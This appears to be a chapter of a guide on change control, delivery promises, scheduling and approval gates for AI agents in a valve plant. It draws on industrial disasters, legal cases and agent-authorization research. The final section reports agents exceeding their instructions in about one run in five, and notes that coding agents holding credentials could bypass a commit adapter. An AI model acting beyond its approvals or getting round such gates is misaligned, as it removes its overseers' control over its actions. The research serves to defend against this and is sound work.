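In the car industry the customer also approves changes. Under the production part approval process (PPAP), a supplier submits evidence that it can make a part to specification. General Motors vice president Godown (2014) told Congress in *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* that the company must approve any change to fit, form or function, even if the supplier designed the part. But GM could make a supplier "self-certified" for a part. The supplier still had to complete every step, but the part reached final approval without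 GM's signature. This saves time with a reliable supplier, but it lets the supplier approve its own part.

Other manufacturers put the duty in their purchase terms. CPI AdamWorks (2023) forbids sellers from changing materials, processes or software without prior written approval from its buyer. If the valve plant's customer has a clause like this, the plant's engineers cannot authorise the EPDM seals without the customer's written approval.

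### Flixborough and management of change

In March 1974, staff at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, found a crack in one of six linked reactors. They removed that reactor and connected its neighbours with a temporary bent pipe that had flexible bellows at both ends. They treated this as a routine plumbing job. Nobody calculated whether the assembly could withstand the forces on it, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. On 1 June the pipe gave way, causing an explosion that killed 28 people.

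The disaster helped to establish management of change, the practice of reviewing every modification to a hazardous plant before making it. In the United States the practice became compulsory for many sites with highly hazardous chemicals under OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). (OSHA is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration.)

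Section 1910.119(l) of OSHA's rule requires employers to have written procedures for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before making a change, employers must address its technical basis, effect on safety and health, any new operating instructions, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. They must also train the affected workers before restarting the process. The rule does not guarantee independent approval, because the employer chooses who authorises the change.

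The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which means a replacement that satisfies the design specification. A technician can swap a worn fluorocarbon seal for a new one of the same specification without a review. An EPDM seal does not qualify, even if it has the same dimensions, because a different material of construction is a change under the guidance OSHA publishes with the rule.

The exemption matters to the valve plant even if the rule does not cover its own site. Suppose a customer that runs a chemical process orders a spare valve, and the plant ships one with EPDM seals under the old part number. The customer's technician will reasonably assume it is a replacement in kind and install it without a review. The mislabelled change would bypass both the plant's safeguards and the customer's.

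### Temporary and emergency changes

OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes. It recommends setting a time limit, because these changes otherwise tend to become permanent, and checking afterwards that staff have restored the original equipment and procedures. A temporary change needs the same review as a permanent one, since a time limit would not have made the pipe at Flixborough any safer.

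A plant can limit a temporary change by date, quantity or both. When the change reaches its limit, it should lapse unless somebody reviews the evidence again and approves an extension. An agent can count the days and list everything the plant made under the change, but it should not renew the change itself.

In an emergency there may be no time for a full review. Suppose a hose on the pressure test bench starts leaking at 10 pm while the bench is under pressure. The shift supervisor may need to connect a temporary drain line to bring the pressure down safely. The plant can authorise supervisors in advance to make such changes, but only to make equipment safe and only until the next morning. An engineer who was not involved then decides whether to remove the line or put it through the normal procedure.

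The supervisor should not be allowed to use emergency authority to fit a weaker hose so that testing can continue. The customer's stopped production line is costing money, but the rush order is not an emergency because leaving 60 valves in a warehouse does not endanger anyone at the plant.

### The ignition switch at General Motors

In the 2000s General Motors (GM) sold small cars whose ignition switch turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving, which cut the power steering and power brakes and could disable the airbags. In a settlement with the U.S. Department of Justice (2015), GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have contributed to the airbags not inflating.

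GM's specification required at least 15 newton-centimetres of torque to turn the switch out of "run". The supplier's tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that an early version fell short. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, approved production anyway.

In about January 2006, at GM's direction, the supplier Delphi submitted a revised switch with a spring that made the key harder to turn. DeGiorgio approved it in April. Claims Journal (2014) quotes Delphi correspondence from May recording that he had agreed to make the change without changing GM's part number. This went against accepted GM practice, and it meant nobody could tell the old and new switches apart without opening them.

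DeGiorgio remembered none of this and offered no explanation for keeping the number, according to the report by Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor GM hired to investigate. Automotive News Europe's *Blame for 'switch from hell' falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014) quotes the report.

The decision may not have seemed unusual to Delphi. Its chief executive told the Senate that carmakers had requested 120,000 changes to its parts in the previous year and that only 40% came with an updated part number, according to Amend (2014), *GM, Delphi Testify on Ignition Switch; Industry Issue May Exist*. Many of the other changes may have been too minor to need one, so the figure does not show how common the mistake was.

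The unchanged number made the defect harder to trace. General Motors' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Ignition Switch* (2014), a set of internal slides, lists 248 reports for 2005 cars that might involve the key turning, 22 for 2007 cars and 2 for 2008 cars. The investigators did not know why the problem had faded. In May 2012 they measured switches from 44 vehicles in a salvage yard and found that the torque rose partway through the 2007 model year. When an investigator asked DeGiorgio about changes that could explain the difference, he denied there were any.

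In April 2013 a lawyer suing GM over a fatal crash showed DeGiorgio X-rays of an old switch and a newer one. DeGiorgio took two switches apart the next day and saw that they differed. In October GM received documents from Delphi confirming the change, and it announced the first recall in February 2014.

Valukas concluded that GM would very likely have recalled the cars earlier if others at the company had known of the change. But the part number does not explain the whole delay. Some GM staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable the airbags, and the company still took about 20 months to tell the regulator.

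The two official accounts differ on whether DeGiorgio hid the change. Valukas wrote that DeGiorgio failed to document it and told no one. GM admitted in the settlement that it had documented the change internally and that other engineers knew of it. A note from March 2007 mentions the increased torque. If the second account is right, the information existed, but investigators who relied on the part number had no reason to look for it.

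GM let the same engineer approve a part change and decide whether the part got a new number. DeGiorgio had approved the weak switch, approved its replacement and chosen to keep the part number, and he was also the person investigators later questioned. *GM Pledges to Fix Safety 'Failures,' But Questions Remain* (Amend, 2014) reports that GM afterwards paired a specifications analyst with the engineer on every part change to make sure the records are accurate. This should help if the analyst can refuse to process a change that has the wrong number. Somebody other than DeGiorgio also needed to decide what the change meant for the cars already on the road, which still had the weak switch.

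Having a second engineer test the new switch would not have helped, because the switch was better than the old one and passed its validation. Delphi knew that the switch had changed but kept the same part number. It had little reason to object because, according to its chief executive, carmakers control part numbers. GM's recall committees could not compare the two switches because they knew of only one.

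### What agents do with change requests

Much of the work on a change request is searching for information and chasing people for answers, which suits an agent. Microsoft's *Accelerate innovation with AI* (2025) announced a preview of an agent for managing product changes. When an engineer or planner starts a change, the agent identifies the affected products and plants, drafts the request and sends it to reviewers in sequence. After they approve it, the agent updates the bill of materials in the ERP.

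One early user, Coca-Cola Beverages Africa, makes more than 1,000 changes a year to its bottle moulds alone. Microsoft reports that steps that used to take the company days of back-and-forth now take hours or less. It also says that, more generally, the agent can cut approval times from weeks to days. The announcement includes no figures for how often the agent overlooks an affected product or picks the wrong reviewer.

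An agent can speed up approval without making review less careful. If a request waits in inboxes for two weeks and takes reviewers three hours to read (illustrative figures), an agent can remove most of the wait without shortening the reading time. A plant should measure waiting and reading time separately, because a sharp drop in reading time may mean that reviewers have stopped reading the requests.

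An agent that chooses the reviewers for a change is in effect deciding how significant the change is. If it asks only purchasing to review a switch to stainless bolts, it has treated the change as minor, and the design engineer may never hear of it. The head of engineering should therefore own the rules for who reviews what, and the agent should apply them without being able to edit them.

An agent's impact analysis is limited by the links in the data. For example, the agent can find every valve that uses a plated bolt within seconds, but it may miss that the bolt's torque range depends on the plating unless an engineer recorded the reason for the range. Reviewers should see which systems the agent searched so they can consider what information those systems lack.

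Microsoft is also working with PTC, the maker of the PLM system Windchill, to connect agents in the PLM with agents in the ERP. This could stop purchasing from continuing to buy to an old drawing, which is a common failure. But a wrongly approved change would also reach purchasing sooner, so the plant has to ensure the agent can write only what the reviewers approved.

### Reviewing the seal substitution

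The valve plant's agent can do much of the seal comparison. It can check that the two rings have the same dimensions and similar hardness, compare their temperature ranges, list the other valves that use the fluorocarbon seal, and find the customer's contract terms on changes. It can also classify the change correctly if the plant's rules count any new material that touches the fluid as a major change.

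It may miss properties that nobody entered in a system:

- The fluid. EPDM suits water and glycol coolants but not mineral oil, and the order lists only a valve size and a pressure.
- Occasional exposure. A line that carries water all year may get a flush with an oily cleaner every summer.
- The assembly grease. Assemblers often grease a seal before fitting it, and a petroleum-based grease can make EPDM swell before the valve leaves the plant.
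- The exact compound. Two rubbers sold as EPDM can have different ingredients and age differently.
- Long-term sealing. Rubber under constant pressure slowly loses its spring, which a short test will not reveal.

Assuming that a part suits a job because it looks right is an old mistake. NRC's *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs* (1991) reported on 13 team inspections by the US nuclear regulator between 1986 and 1989. The inspectors found a common weakness in how nuclear plants bought ordinary commercial parts for safety-related uses. In a number of cases, the plants had no adequate programme to make sure that the parts were suitable.

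Three people have to agree before the valves can ship with EPDM seals, and each needs different evidence.

| Person | What they decide | Evidence they need |
|---|---|---|
| Design engineer | Whether EPDM will work in this valve | The seal maker's data for the exact compound, the grease, and the customer's fluids and temperatures in writing |
| Customer's engineer | Whether the changed valve suits their equipment | A notice that names both materials and the limits on use |
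| Quality manager | Whether these valves match the approved change | Seal batch records, test results and markings on the valves |

The design engineer can approve the change independently, because the request came from the sales coordinator's agent. The sales coordinator should pass on the question about fluids but not answer it, because a guess such as "probably water" would be convenient for them.

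The customer's engineer replies that 48 of the valves are for cooling water and 12 are for a lubricating-oil line. The assemblers confirm that they used a silicone grease, which does not harm EPDM, and the seal maker's data cover the water's temperature and additives. The design engineer approves EPDM for the 48 cooling-water valves and refuses it for the other 12.

If the customer had not known what fluid was in the line, the engineer could have soaked a few seals in a sample of it and measured how much they swelled. That test takes days, so the answer on Friday would have been no.

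The 48 valves get their own part number and a tag that reads "water service only", because a technician at the customer's site might otherwise move one to the oil line years later. The approval is temporary and covers only those 48 serial numbers, so an agent that later finds it in the files cannot use it as permission for another order. The drawing still specifies fluorocarbon.

The quality manager can now consider releasing the 48 valves, except any on hold for another reason. The other 12 need new seals and another pressure test once the fluorocarbon stock arrives next week. The sales coordinator's Friday delivery is at least 12 valves short, and the supply-chain planner has to decide what to promise instead.

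## Schedule commitments and work-order priority

The supply-chain planner can ship at most 48 valves on Friday and has two things to change: the plant's own schedule, which lists the jobs staff intend to do and their order, and the delivery date the customer is relying on.

The schedule only records what the factory intends to do, so the planner can recalculate it every hour with little disruption. But changing a delivery date can cost the customer money, because they may have planned to restart their production line around the old one.

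In an ERP, a planned date can look like a date confirmed to the customer, since both are dates on an order. A plant that uses agents should keep the two in separate fields and let agents change the planned date but not the confirmed one. If the ERP emails customers whenever the planned date changes, every recalculation will look to them like a new promise.

### What the plant can still promise

Planners use a figure called available-to-promise (ATP) to work out what they can offer customers. APICS (2019), a professional body for supply-chain staff, defines it as "the uncommitted portion of a company's inventory and planned production".

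Suppose a customer asks for 60 standard valves this week. The plant has 40 in stock, will finish 100 more, and has committed 120 to other customers:

40 + 100 − 120 = 20

Promising 60 valves would take 40 from customers who were already promised them. An agent that checked only the stock would miss this, because 40 valves are on the shelf when the request arrives.

Companies calculate the figure in slightly different ways. Oracle's *Available to Promise Calculation* also subtracts safety stock, so a reserve of 10 valves would reduce the figure from 20 to 10. Oracle never includes forecasts, so it would not reserve any of the 20 for a customer who buys 30 valves every month but has not yet sent this month's order. An experienced planner might keep some back. Planned production can also fall short, and if 5% of the 100 new valves fail their tests, the figure drops from 20 to 15.

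If two agents both see that 20 valves are available before either confirms an order, each can promise all 20 to a different customer. To prevent this, the ERP has to reserve the valves in the same step that confirms the order, and reject the second reservation.

ATP counts only what the plant already plans to make. For the rush order, the agent also looked for parts and assembly time to build 60 extra valves, a calculation known as capable-to-promise. It found the time by delaying another customer's 40 valves. That may be the right choice, but it puts one promise at risk to make another, so the planner accountable for both should decide.

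### Frozen periods

Many plants freeze the schedule shortly before work begins. In this frozen period, perhaps the next three days, jobs keep their place unless a manager agrees to move them. Planners may swap jobs scheduled for the few weeks after that if the materials are available, and they can move later jobs freely.

The freeze protects work that staff have already done. By Tuesday afternoon a storekeeper may have put the parts for Wednesday's job on a trolley, and a technician may have fitted the tooling. If hourly re-planning adds four 45-minute changeovers a day (illustrative figures), the station loses three hours of daily production, even if each new sequence looked slightly better than the last.

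Changes also spread to suppliers. When a job moves forward by two days, the plant needs the bodies, stems and seals sooner. Planners call a schedule that keeps changing like this "nervous". A supervisor who has seen Thursday's list change six times may start keeping a private list, and then the MES no longer shows what the plant is doing.

One remedy is to have the agent propose a new sequence only if it saves more time than the extra changeovers take. The freeze also needs its own check in the software. In Oracle's system, the time fence, which limits changes to the plan, does not affect the available-to-promise (ATP) figure.

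### When an agent's promise binds the company

In the United States, apparent authority can bind a company to a delivery date that its agent gave without permission. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* defines apparent authority as someone's power to bind a company when an outsider reasonably believes they have the authority to do so and that belief is traceable to the company's own words or conduct. A sales coordinator who has confirmed dates for years may therefore bind the plant, even if an internal rule reserves dates for the planner.

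A company may be bound by contracts made through its software, even though software is not a person. McDermott Will & Emery's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) retells an illustration from the Restatement, a scholarly summary of American case law. An owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a shop, which bills the owner. When the dog starts making trips the owner did not authorise, the owner still has to pay, because the dog is a means by which the owner makes contracts, even though it is not legally an agent.

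American legislation deals with software more directly. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, the state's version of the rule on automated transactions, allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. In one example from the drafters, a carmaker's computer orders parts, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment.

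UETA's drafters regarded an electronic agent as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. They also foresaw that software might one day act autonomously, and left courts room to take that into account. Under UETA, the lack of human involvement does not by itself prevent an automated exchange from forming a contract. Ordinary contract law still decides everything else, including whether the exchange is a contract.

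The United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL, 2024) has drafted a Model Law on Automated Contracting that explicitly covers systems with unpredictable output. Businesses can agree in advance on how to determine whose action an automated message is. If they don't, it counts as the action of whoever uses the system to send such messages, even if the result was unexpected. In its guide to the text, UNCITRAL distinguishes this attribution from liability, which other laws decide. The Model Law does not itself require human oversight.

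Under an optional article, a customer could not rely on an automated action that the company could not reasonably have expected, if the customer knew or should have known that the company did not expect it. If the valve plant's agent offered 6,000 valves by Friday, a regular customer would probably realise that something was wrong. An offer of 60 by Friday would look ordinary, so the article would give the plant little protection if its agent had promised a plausible date that the plant could not meet.

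### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a consumer small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A chatbot had told a passenger that they could apply for a bereavement fare after buying a ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal called the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions "a remarkable submission" and awarded the passenger C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

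The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation and did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that the information was accurate, and the passenger had reasonably relied on it. A factory's customer could make the same argument after paying a fitter to wait for valves that never came. But a court might expect a business to do more checking than a bereaved traveller, and commercial contracts often limit such claims.

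The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result in a case about a chatbot that gave a user the wrong location for a university campus. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that the chatbot insisted it was right and offered the user 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, and that the offer did not bind the developer. Gowling WLG, a law firm, notes that the judgment is final because neither party appealed.

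Another reason, Sixth Tone reports, was that the developer had not authorised the chatbot to express intent on the company's behalf. A plant that connects an agent to its order desk to confirm dates would find it harder to argue that the agent lacked that authority.

The closest case between businesses, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), predates today's agents. A fault on Quoine's trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrency at roughly 250 times the market rate, and Quoine reversed the trades. Singapore's highest court held that it had no right to do so. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew. The defendants in this case and in *Moffatt* both lost, and Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* points out that both had argued that the software was more than a tool.

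Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* describes a dispute that ended without a ruling. A Toronto car dealer's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a car. The dealer withdrew the offer and said the real figure was C$20,000, but honoured the original offer after a broadcaster asked about it. A manager explained that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the customer's outstanding loan as the dealer's offer. From then on, only employees would present offers.

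| Source | Legal status | Who it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Law in every US state except New York | Businesses and consumers |
| Restatement of Agency | A summary of case law, not legislation | Anyone acting through an agent |
| UNCITRAL Model Law | A model that binds nobody until a country enacts it | Parties to automated contracts |
| *Quoine v B2C2* | Ruling by Singapore's highest court | Two companies |
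| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Small-claims decision in British Columbia | A consumer |
| Hangzhou chatbot case | First-instance ruling in China | An individual user |

A plant should therefore not rely on an agent's lack of authority to protect it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* lists other grounds for a claim, including misrepresentation and apparent authority. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that English courts will apply existing principles much as the tribunal did in *Moffatt*, although the decision does not bind them.

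The plant can use its contracts to reduce uncertainty about which dates are binding. For example, it could agree with customers that a date is binding only when the ERP sends a confirmation approved by the planner, and have the agent call every other date an estimate. The plant also has to treat those dates as estimates, because if it treats them as firm for a year, customers may reasonably start to rely on them.

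### Which customer waits

Even if the agent makes no new commitments, it can break existing ones by changing the sequence of work. Suppose three orders are waiting for the same assembly station (all figures are illustrative).

| Customer | Order arrived | Assembly time | Due in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewery | First | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| Shipyard | Second | 4 hours | 11 hours |
| Hospital | Third | 2 hours | 9 hours |

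The three jobs need 12 hours and the last is due in 11, so at least one customer will get their valves late. Three common rules would each make a different customer's order late.

| Rule | Sequence | Who is late | Average finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Brewery, shipyard, hospital | Hospital, by 3 hours | 9.3 hours |
| Shortest job first | Hospital, shipyard, brewery | Brewery, by 4 hours | 6.7 hours |
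| Earliest due date first | Brewery, hospital, shipyard | Shipyard, by 1 hour | 8.7 hours |

All three rules are defensible. First come, first served is easy to explain to customers. For jobs waiting at a single station, shortest job first gives the lowest average finishing time, and earliest due date first keeps the longest delay as short as possible.

An agent might instead minimise the penalties for late delivery. If these are $100 an hour for the brewery, $300 for the hospital and $1,000 for the shipyard, making the brewery wait costs the least, at $400. But if the hospital's contract has no penalty clause, making the hospital wait is cheapest, even though it may need its valves most.

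The choice of rule is therefore a decision about customers, so the production manager and the supply-chain planner should make it together. The agent should not be able to change the rule or the penalties it uses. The manager and planner also need to set a limit on waiting time, because with shortest job first, a long job may never start if short ones keep arriving.

### Maintenance that never reaches the top

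The same thing can happen to maintenance, where it is harder to notice. Unlike a late customer order, a late test on a safety device draws no complaints until the device fails.

Suppose the valve plant's test bench has a relief valve that protects the technician by opening if the pressure rises too far, and the relief valve's annual test is due. The agent ranks maintenance jobs by how much lost production they would prevent, and the test scores close to zero because the bench runs equally well without it. The crew completes ten jobs a week, and enough new ones arrive to keep the test in eleventh place. After six months, the test has been left off 26 weekly lists, although nobody decided to postpone it.

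A standard approximation shows how the risk grows. Let λ be the rate at which the relief valve develops faults that only a test would reveal, and T the time between tests. The average chance that the valve won't work when needed is about

λT / 2

If λ is 0.02 a year, yearly testing gives a chance of 1%. Delaying a test by one week raises this only to about 1.02%, so each postponement looks harmless, but with three years between tests the chance is 3%.

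The US process-safety rule that requires sites with highly hazardous chemicals to review changes also covers maintenance. Under section 1910.119(j), employers must inspect and test equipment as often as the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice require. If equipment is outside its acceptable limits, they must correct the problem "before further use", or in a safe and timely manner if they take the necessary steps to keep the operation safe in the meantime. Ranking the repair below other work orders does not meet that condition by itself. The rule does not name who must approve a delay.

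### Texas City

The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 report on BP's Texas City refinery describes an explosion at a unit that was restarted with faulty instruments. On 23 March 2005, operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid during the restart. Shortly before the explosion, the level indicator showed about 8 feet and falling, while the liquid had reached about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

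BP had started the unit despite earlier reports of faults in the level indicator, a pressure control valve and the sight glass (a window for checking the level by eye). The Board also found that poor maintenance had allowed equipment to run until it failed, and that cost-cutting and production pressure had weakened safety.

People made these decisions without ranking software, but an agent that scored each repair separately could easily make the same mistake. A broken level indicator and a dirty sight glass can each seem tolerable if operators can rely on the other to check the level. To avoid this, the CMMS should link all the instruments that protect the same equipment and show their faults together. If several are faulty, the equipment should not start until staff have repaired them or an accountable person outside production has approved another safeguard.

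A safety engineer should decide which jobs are safety-critical before an agent ranks any work orders, and the agent should not be able to lower a job's classification. The agent may bring a safety-critical job forward, but postponing one should require approval from someone who is not responsible for production output. For each postponement, the maintenance manager should record the reason, the temporary safeguard, the new date and the number of earlier postponements.

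### What scheduling agents do so far

Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, makes more than a thousand products a year and often has to change over its lines. When a rush order arrives, agents run simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups, so a planner doesn't have to query each system. NVIDIA, a supplier, reports that the system can cut costs by up to 20%, but gives no baseline or error rate.

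Simulation alone does not reschedule jobs or commit a factory to delivery dates. Siemens and NVIDIA have jointly announced that they want to go further at the Erlangen plant, with AI testing improvements virtually and turning the validated ones into changes on the shop floor. The plant would then have to decide which changes still need a person's approval.

Rockwell Automation's *Agentic AI in Manufacturing* describes how several agents could handle a carmaker's high-priority order while balancing existing commitments. One validates the request, another reallocates capacity, a third confirms that the parts will arrive in time, and others check the inspection requirements. Rockwell, which sells manufacturing software, gives no measured results. The example also doesn't cover a week in which the plant cannot keep all its commitments, when it matters most whose order goes first.

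*Starjob* (2025) trained a small language model on 130,000 scheduling problems with solutions. On benchmark problems, the model produced better schedules than simple priority rules did, and it beat an earlier neural network by about 15% on one benchmark set and 8% on another.

*ReflecSched* (2025) tested scheduling under changing conditions, which are closer to a real shop floor. Language models that chose each job directly tended to make short-sighted choices and overlook information in long prompts. When the system first simulated several ordinary scheduling rules and gave the model a summary of the results, it beat the direct approach in 71% of comparisons. Today's models are stronger, but the result still supports letting an agent run simulations and conventional optimisers instead of working out the sequence unaided.

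Both studies judged a schedule mainly by how soon the last job finished. All three sequences for the brewery, the shipyard and the hospital are equally good by that measure, because each takes 12 hours. An agent could therefore score very well on these benchmarks and still make the wrong customer wait.

### How much an agent may change alone

Speed is the best reason to let an agent resequence jobs without approval. If a machine breaks down at 2 am and six people wait three hours for a planner, the plant loses 18 hours of work. The agent can move their jobs to another machine in a minute, and the planner can reverse most of the changes in the morning. A planner who has to approve 50 small changes a day may also stop reading them.

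But an operator may start the new job at 2:05, and reversing the change would then mean interrupting that job. Small delays can also add up, as small changes to a machine setting do, so the plant should measure every delay from the date it confirmed to the customer.

The agent can reasonably resequence alone outside the frozen period if the plant can still meet every confirmed date and no safety-critical job moves back. For other changes, the limits could look like this:

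| Proposed change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Resequence jobs outside the frozen period, with all confirmed dates still safe | The agent, within a standing limit |
| Move jobs inside the frozen period, with all confirmed dates still safe | The production manager, or the shift supervisor at night |
| Make a confirmed delivery late | The supply-chain planner |
| Promise standard valves from released, unreserved stock | The agent, up to a quantity the planner sets |
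| Promise anything else | The supply-chain planner |
| Postpone ordinary maintenance within its permitted interval | The agent, once per job |
| Postpone other ordinary maintenance | The maintenance manager |
| Postpone safety-critical maintenance | The maintenance manager, with independent approval |

Letting the agent promise valves from stock is an exception to the rule that a person approves anything outsiders rely on. The exception is reasonable because the valves have already passed their tests and the ERP can reserve them immediately.

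The table is a proposal for company policy, since no general law requires a person to approve a delivery date or a job sequence. Customers' contracts can require this approval, and safety rules limit which maintenance a plant may delay. The EU's AI Act is relevant mainly if the agent also assigns jobs to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

### Friday's new promises

The leaking valve is still on hold and turns out to be one of the 48 for cooling water. Once the quality manager has released the others, the planner can promise the first customer 47 valves that afternoon. The fluorocarbon seals should arrive on Tuesday, so the planner promises the remaining 13 valves for Thursday, which leaves time to fit the seals and test the valves.

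The second customer's 40 valves are due on Monday. The agent proposes building them over the weekend and postponing the test bench's maintenance by another week. The maintenance manager refuses, because the overdue work includes the relief valve test, and has the crew do the maintenance on Saturday. The bench will be available on Monday morning, too late to test all 40 valves that day.

The planner phones the second customer to explain the delay and learns that the customer needs only 10 of the 40 valves on Monday and can wait until Thursday for the rest. The agent could not have found this out from the plant's systems, because the order gave a single date for all 40.

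## Making an approval binding in an agent's workflow

By Friday afternoon the design engineer has approved EPDM seals for 48 valves and refused them for the other 12. The maintenance manager has refused to postpone the test bench's maintenance again. These decisions only bind an agent if the plant's software enforces them. Otherwise, an agent with write access to the PLM could still apply the new seal to all 60 valves, and one with write access to the CMMS could still move the maintenance job.

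The plant needs an approval gate, a point in a workflow that an action cannot pass without a valid approval. Many workflows have a step that looks like a gate but does not stop unapproved actions.

### Clicks, log entries and prompts

Clicking "Reject" stores a value in a database. The rejection stops the action only if a later step reads that value and ends the workflow. If the workflow's builder connected the approval form directly to the next step, the workflow continues whether the reviewer approves or rejects the action.

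A log entry such as "Design engineer approved, Friday 11:40" records that somebody made a decision, but not which version of the change they saw, how many valves it covered or which rules applied. Software that checked only for this entry before acting could change all 60 valves, even if the engineer had approved fewer.

An agent whose prompt tells it never to change a drawing without approval will usually comply, but agents in AuthorizationBench went beyond their instructions in about one run in five. NVIDIA's *Agent Blueprint Patterns* warns that "a prompt is not a security boundary" and recommends restricting the agent through its environment.

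Before agents, a person's login often connected the approval to the action, because the engineer who approved a change in the PLM used the same login to make it official. With an agent, the engineer may be asked for approval in a chat window while the agent holds the PLM login. The agent can therefore make the change whether or not the engineer has answered.

### Guarded commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which a separate program, the commit adapter, holds the login for the final action and the agent never does. The agent can prepare and request a change, but only the adapter can carry it out. The adapter first looks for a matching approval in a ledger, a list that software can add to but whose existing entries it cannot change.

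In the valve plant, the agent's own login would let it read drawings and save drafts in the PLM. The adapter would make a draft official only if four conditions hold:

1. The workflow went through the right approval. Before the work starts, a validator checks every route to the action and lists the approval that each one needs. The adapter compares the route the workflow took with that list. If a shortcut for rush orders skips the design engineer, the adapter blocks the change. The record of the route comes from the software that runs the workflow, never from the language model.
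2. The approval and the final check use the same rules. The system fixes the version of the approval rules, and the state of the ledger, when the work begins. An approval that somebody gave under a different version does not count.
3. The change is exactly the one the person approved. The system stores the approval with a hash, a short code calculated from the content. If the agent later adds a 49th valve, the code no longer matches and the adapter blocks the change.
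4. Any reused or automatic decision is valid for this case. An earlier approval has to match the present request, and an automatic rule has to pass its own checks.

If any condition fails, the adapter does nothing and the request goes back for checking or review.

The design works only if the agent cannot reach the adapter's login. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach, so they could bypass an adapter. To prevent this, a plant can issue short-lived passes that each work for one change, let only the adapter reach the PLM over the network, or run the agent in a sandbox that hides the login. It can also combine these measures. Anyone who controls the adapter or the ledger can also defeat the design, so the administrators of either should not instruct agents or approve proposals.

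The researchers tested the record-keeping more than the security. Their validator made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing or wrong approval step. They also converted 271,035 records of past work on code, translations and writing suggestions into the ledger's format. The system exactly reproduced the reviewed content wherever a record included it. But no agent tried to get past the adapter, none of the records included proof of the reviewer's authority, and the researchers did not compare their design with an approval system in use.

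In the translation records, one rule let short passages on low-risk subjects skip review if they passed checks on terminology and structure. Among the passages that skipped review only because of this rule, the recorded human decision differed from the automatic approval about 63% of the time. A rule with results like these needs narrowing, even though a different decision doesn't prove that the translation was wrong.

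The design also assumes one decision-maker at each gate. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude approvals by several people and list them as an open problem, partly because a system would have to deal with reviewers' independence and conflicts of interest. The plant therefore has to add separation of duties itself. If its rules let the sales coordinator review a change that he or she had requested, a guarded commit could work perfectly and still carry out the change once the coordinator approved it.

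### Refused work must stop and approved work must finish

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests both that refused work stops and that approved work finishes if it is still possible and its conditions still hold. The second test is needed because a gate that blocks everything would pass any test of refusals. Finishing approved work can also matter for safety. If the maintenance manager approves taking a faulty test bench out of service and the software loses that approval, technicians will keep using the bench.

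The researchers first tested whether language models follow a decision to approve or refuse an action. Three models each handled 100 situations in a simulated online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, once with an approval and once with a refusal. The researchers checked the shop's records instead of relying on the models' messages. The models carried out none of the 300 refused actions and completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In five of the seven failures, the model asked for confirmation again, once because of a price difference.

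These results are good, but 100 refusals per model is a small sample. The researchers estimate that a model with no failures in 100 could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.7% on similar tasks.

The software around the models was less reliable. CrewAI, a toolkit for building agent workflows, can pause for an approval and resume later. If it paused where parallel branches joined or where the workflow chose a route, it recorded the approval but never restarted the approved step. It lost 336 of 672 approved actions, although all 672 refused actions stayed blocked. After the researchers repaired the code that restarts paused work, all 672 approved actions finished. The researchers had run the same 42 tasks under many conditions, so a plant should not expect to lose half its approvals. But the fault would be hard to notice, because the stored approval looks normal.

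Deng and colleagues found other faults that could affect a factory:

- Two approvals at once. When a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with every model. Separate replies caused no losses.
- Changed conditions. In a banking test with the toolkit Agno, a person approved a transfer on condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve, but the transfer went ahead in all four cases.
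- Withdrawn approvals. A person withdrew one approved transfer and approved another instead. In all four cases, Agno made the first transfer before it processed the new message.

The researchers also examined public workflows for n8n, a program in which users connect services by drawing a diagram. Of the 59 workflows they could compare, four carried out the action even after a refusal. Three of these never checked the answer, so they sent a customer reply, queued a video or published a post either way. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch wrote "Approved" in the status field, and changing that one word fixed the problem. All four diagrams included an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them.

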